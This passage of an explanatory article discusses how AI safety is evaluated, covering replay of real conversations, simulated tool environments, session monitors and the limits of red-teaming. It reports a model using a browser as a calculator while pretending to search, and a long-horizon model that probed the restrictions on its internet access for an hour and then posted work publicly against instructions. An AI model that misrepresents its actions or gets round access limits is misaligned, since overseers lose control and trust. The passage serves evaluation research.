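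|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

Across 60 such forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. Comparing the forecasts with the assumption that rates will not change is a harder test. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts beat that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but their average score was no better. They did better in 8 of the 11 cases where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

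Williams and colleagues also compared replay with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts. In the 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the difficult prompts did so 7 times. The difficult prompts also came from real use, but they were not a random sample of it because OpenAI had chosen prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

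The worst forecast was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The forecast was too low mainly because the replay did not accurately reproduce the model's working environment. The researchers estimate that without such mismatches, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

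Reproducing the environment is hardest when a model uses tools, because its next step depends on files and services that may have changed since the original session. In a study of coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, a second language model imitated the tools' responses, and a third tried to distinguish the imitation from the real session. When the second model had little information to work from, the third mistook the imitation for the real session 11.6% of the time. When the second model had access to the original session, the code as it was then and records of past tool use, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

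Replay, like any other random sample, can miss rare events. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of including one. Evaluators could oversample risky conversations and reweight the results, but they would have to know which conversations are risky.

Replay also relies on past conversations. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The study left out business customers, programmers who connect to the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so its forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic.

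### When a new model changes how people use it

A more capable model can create situations that don't appear in earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI first released it to a limited group of its own staff. They saw "novel failures not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations", and OpenAI paused access.

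In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to an internal chat, but the public contest it was working on asked for submissions on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the restrictions on its internet access, found one and submitted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up at that point. Their sessions would have been a poor source for a replay test because they ended before the situation in which the new model misbehaved.

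The new model was worse at remembering its instructions during long sessions, and some sequences of actions were unacceptable even though each step looked harmless. A test that grades one reply at a time can miss both problems.

OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions and can pause them. It reports that improvement on the new tests coincided with safer behaviour in use, but gives no rates. The company concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, but that testing before release remains essential.

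### What written tests can establish

One failure in a test proves that a model can fail in that way, without any assumption about $Q$. The Python prompts used by Dubiński and colleagues may be rare among real requests, but they revealed a failure that the ordinary questions had missed. Written tests also make it easy to examine dangerous situations that a random sample would almost never contain, just as a company can test its spam filter directly on a rare kind of message.

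Failing to find a fault is weaker evidence than finding one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this point about red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. Red teams can adapt to the system they are testing, but their results depend on who takes part, how many attempts they make and which tools the model has. The report therefore treats field-testing, which measures a system in its working environment, as a complement to tests before release.

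Written tests can also track how a model changes, provided the prompts stay the same. Schreiber and Goldstein ran their 240 prompts on versions of each model saved every few training steps to see when misalignment appeared. They compared each version with one trained on secure code for just as long, so the prompts did not need to be typical of real use for this purpose.

A comparison between two models is similarly sound for the prompts in the test, but it may not hold in use. Across all 27 changes in disallowed content that Williams and colleagues examined, results on OpenAI's difficult prompts correctly predicted whether the new model would do better or worse than the old one in 16 cases. Random guessing would be expected to get 13 or 14 right.
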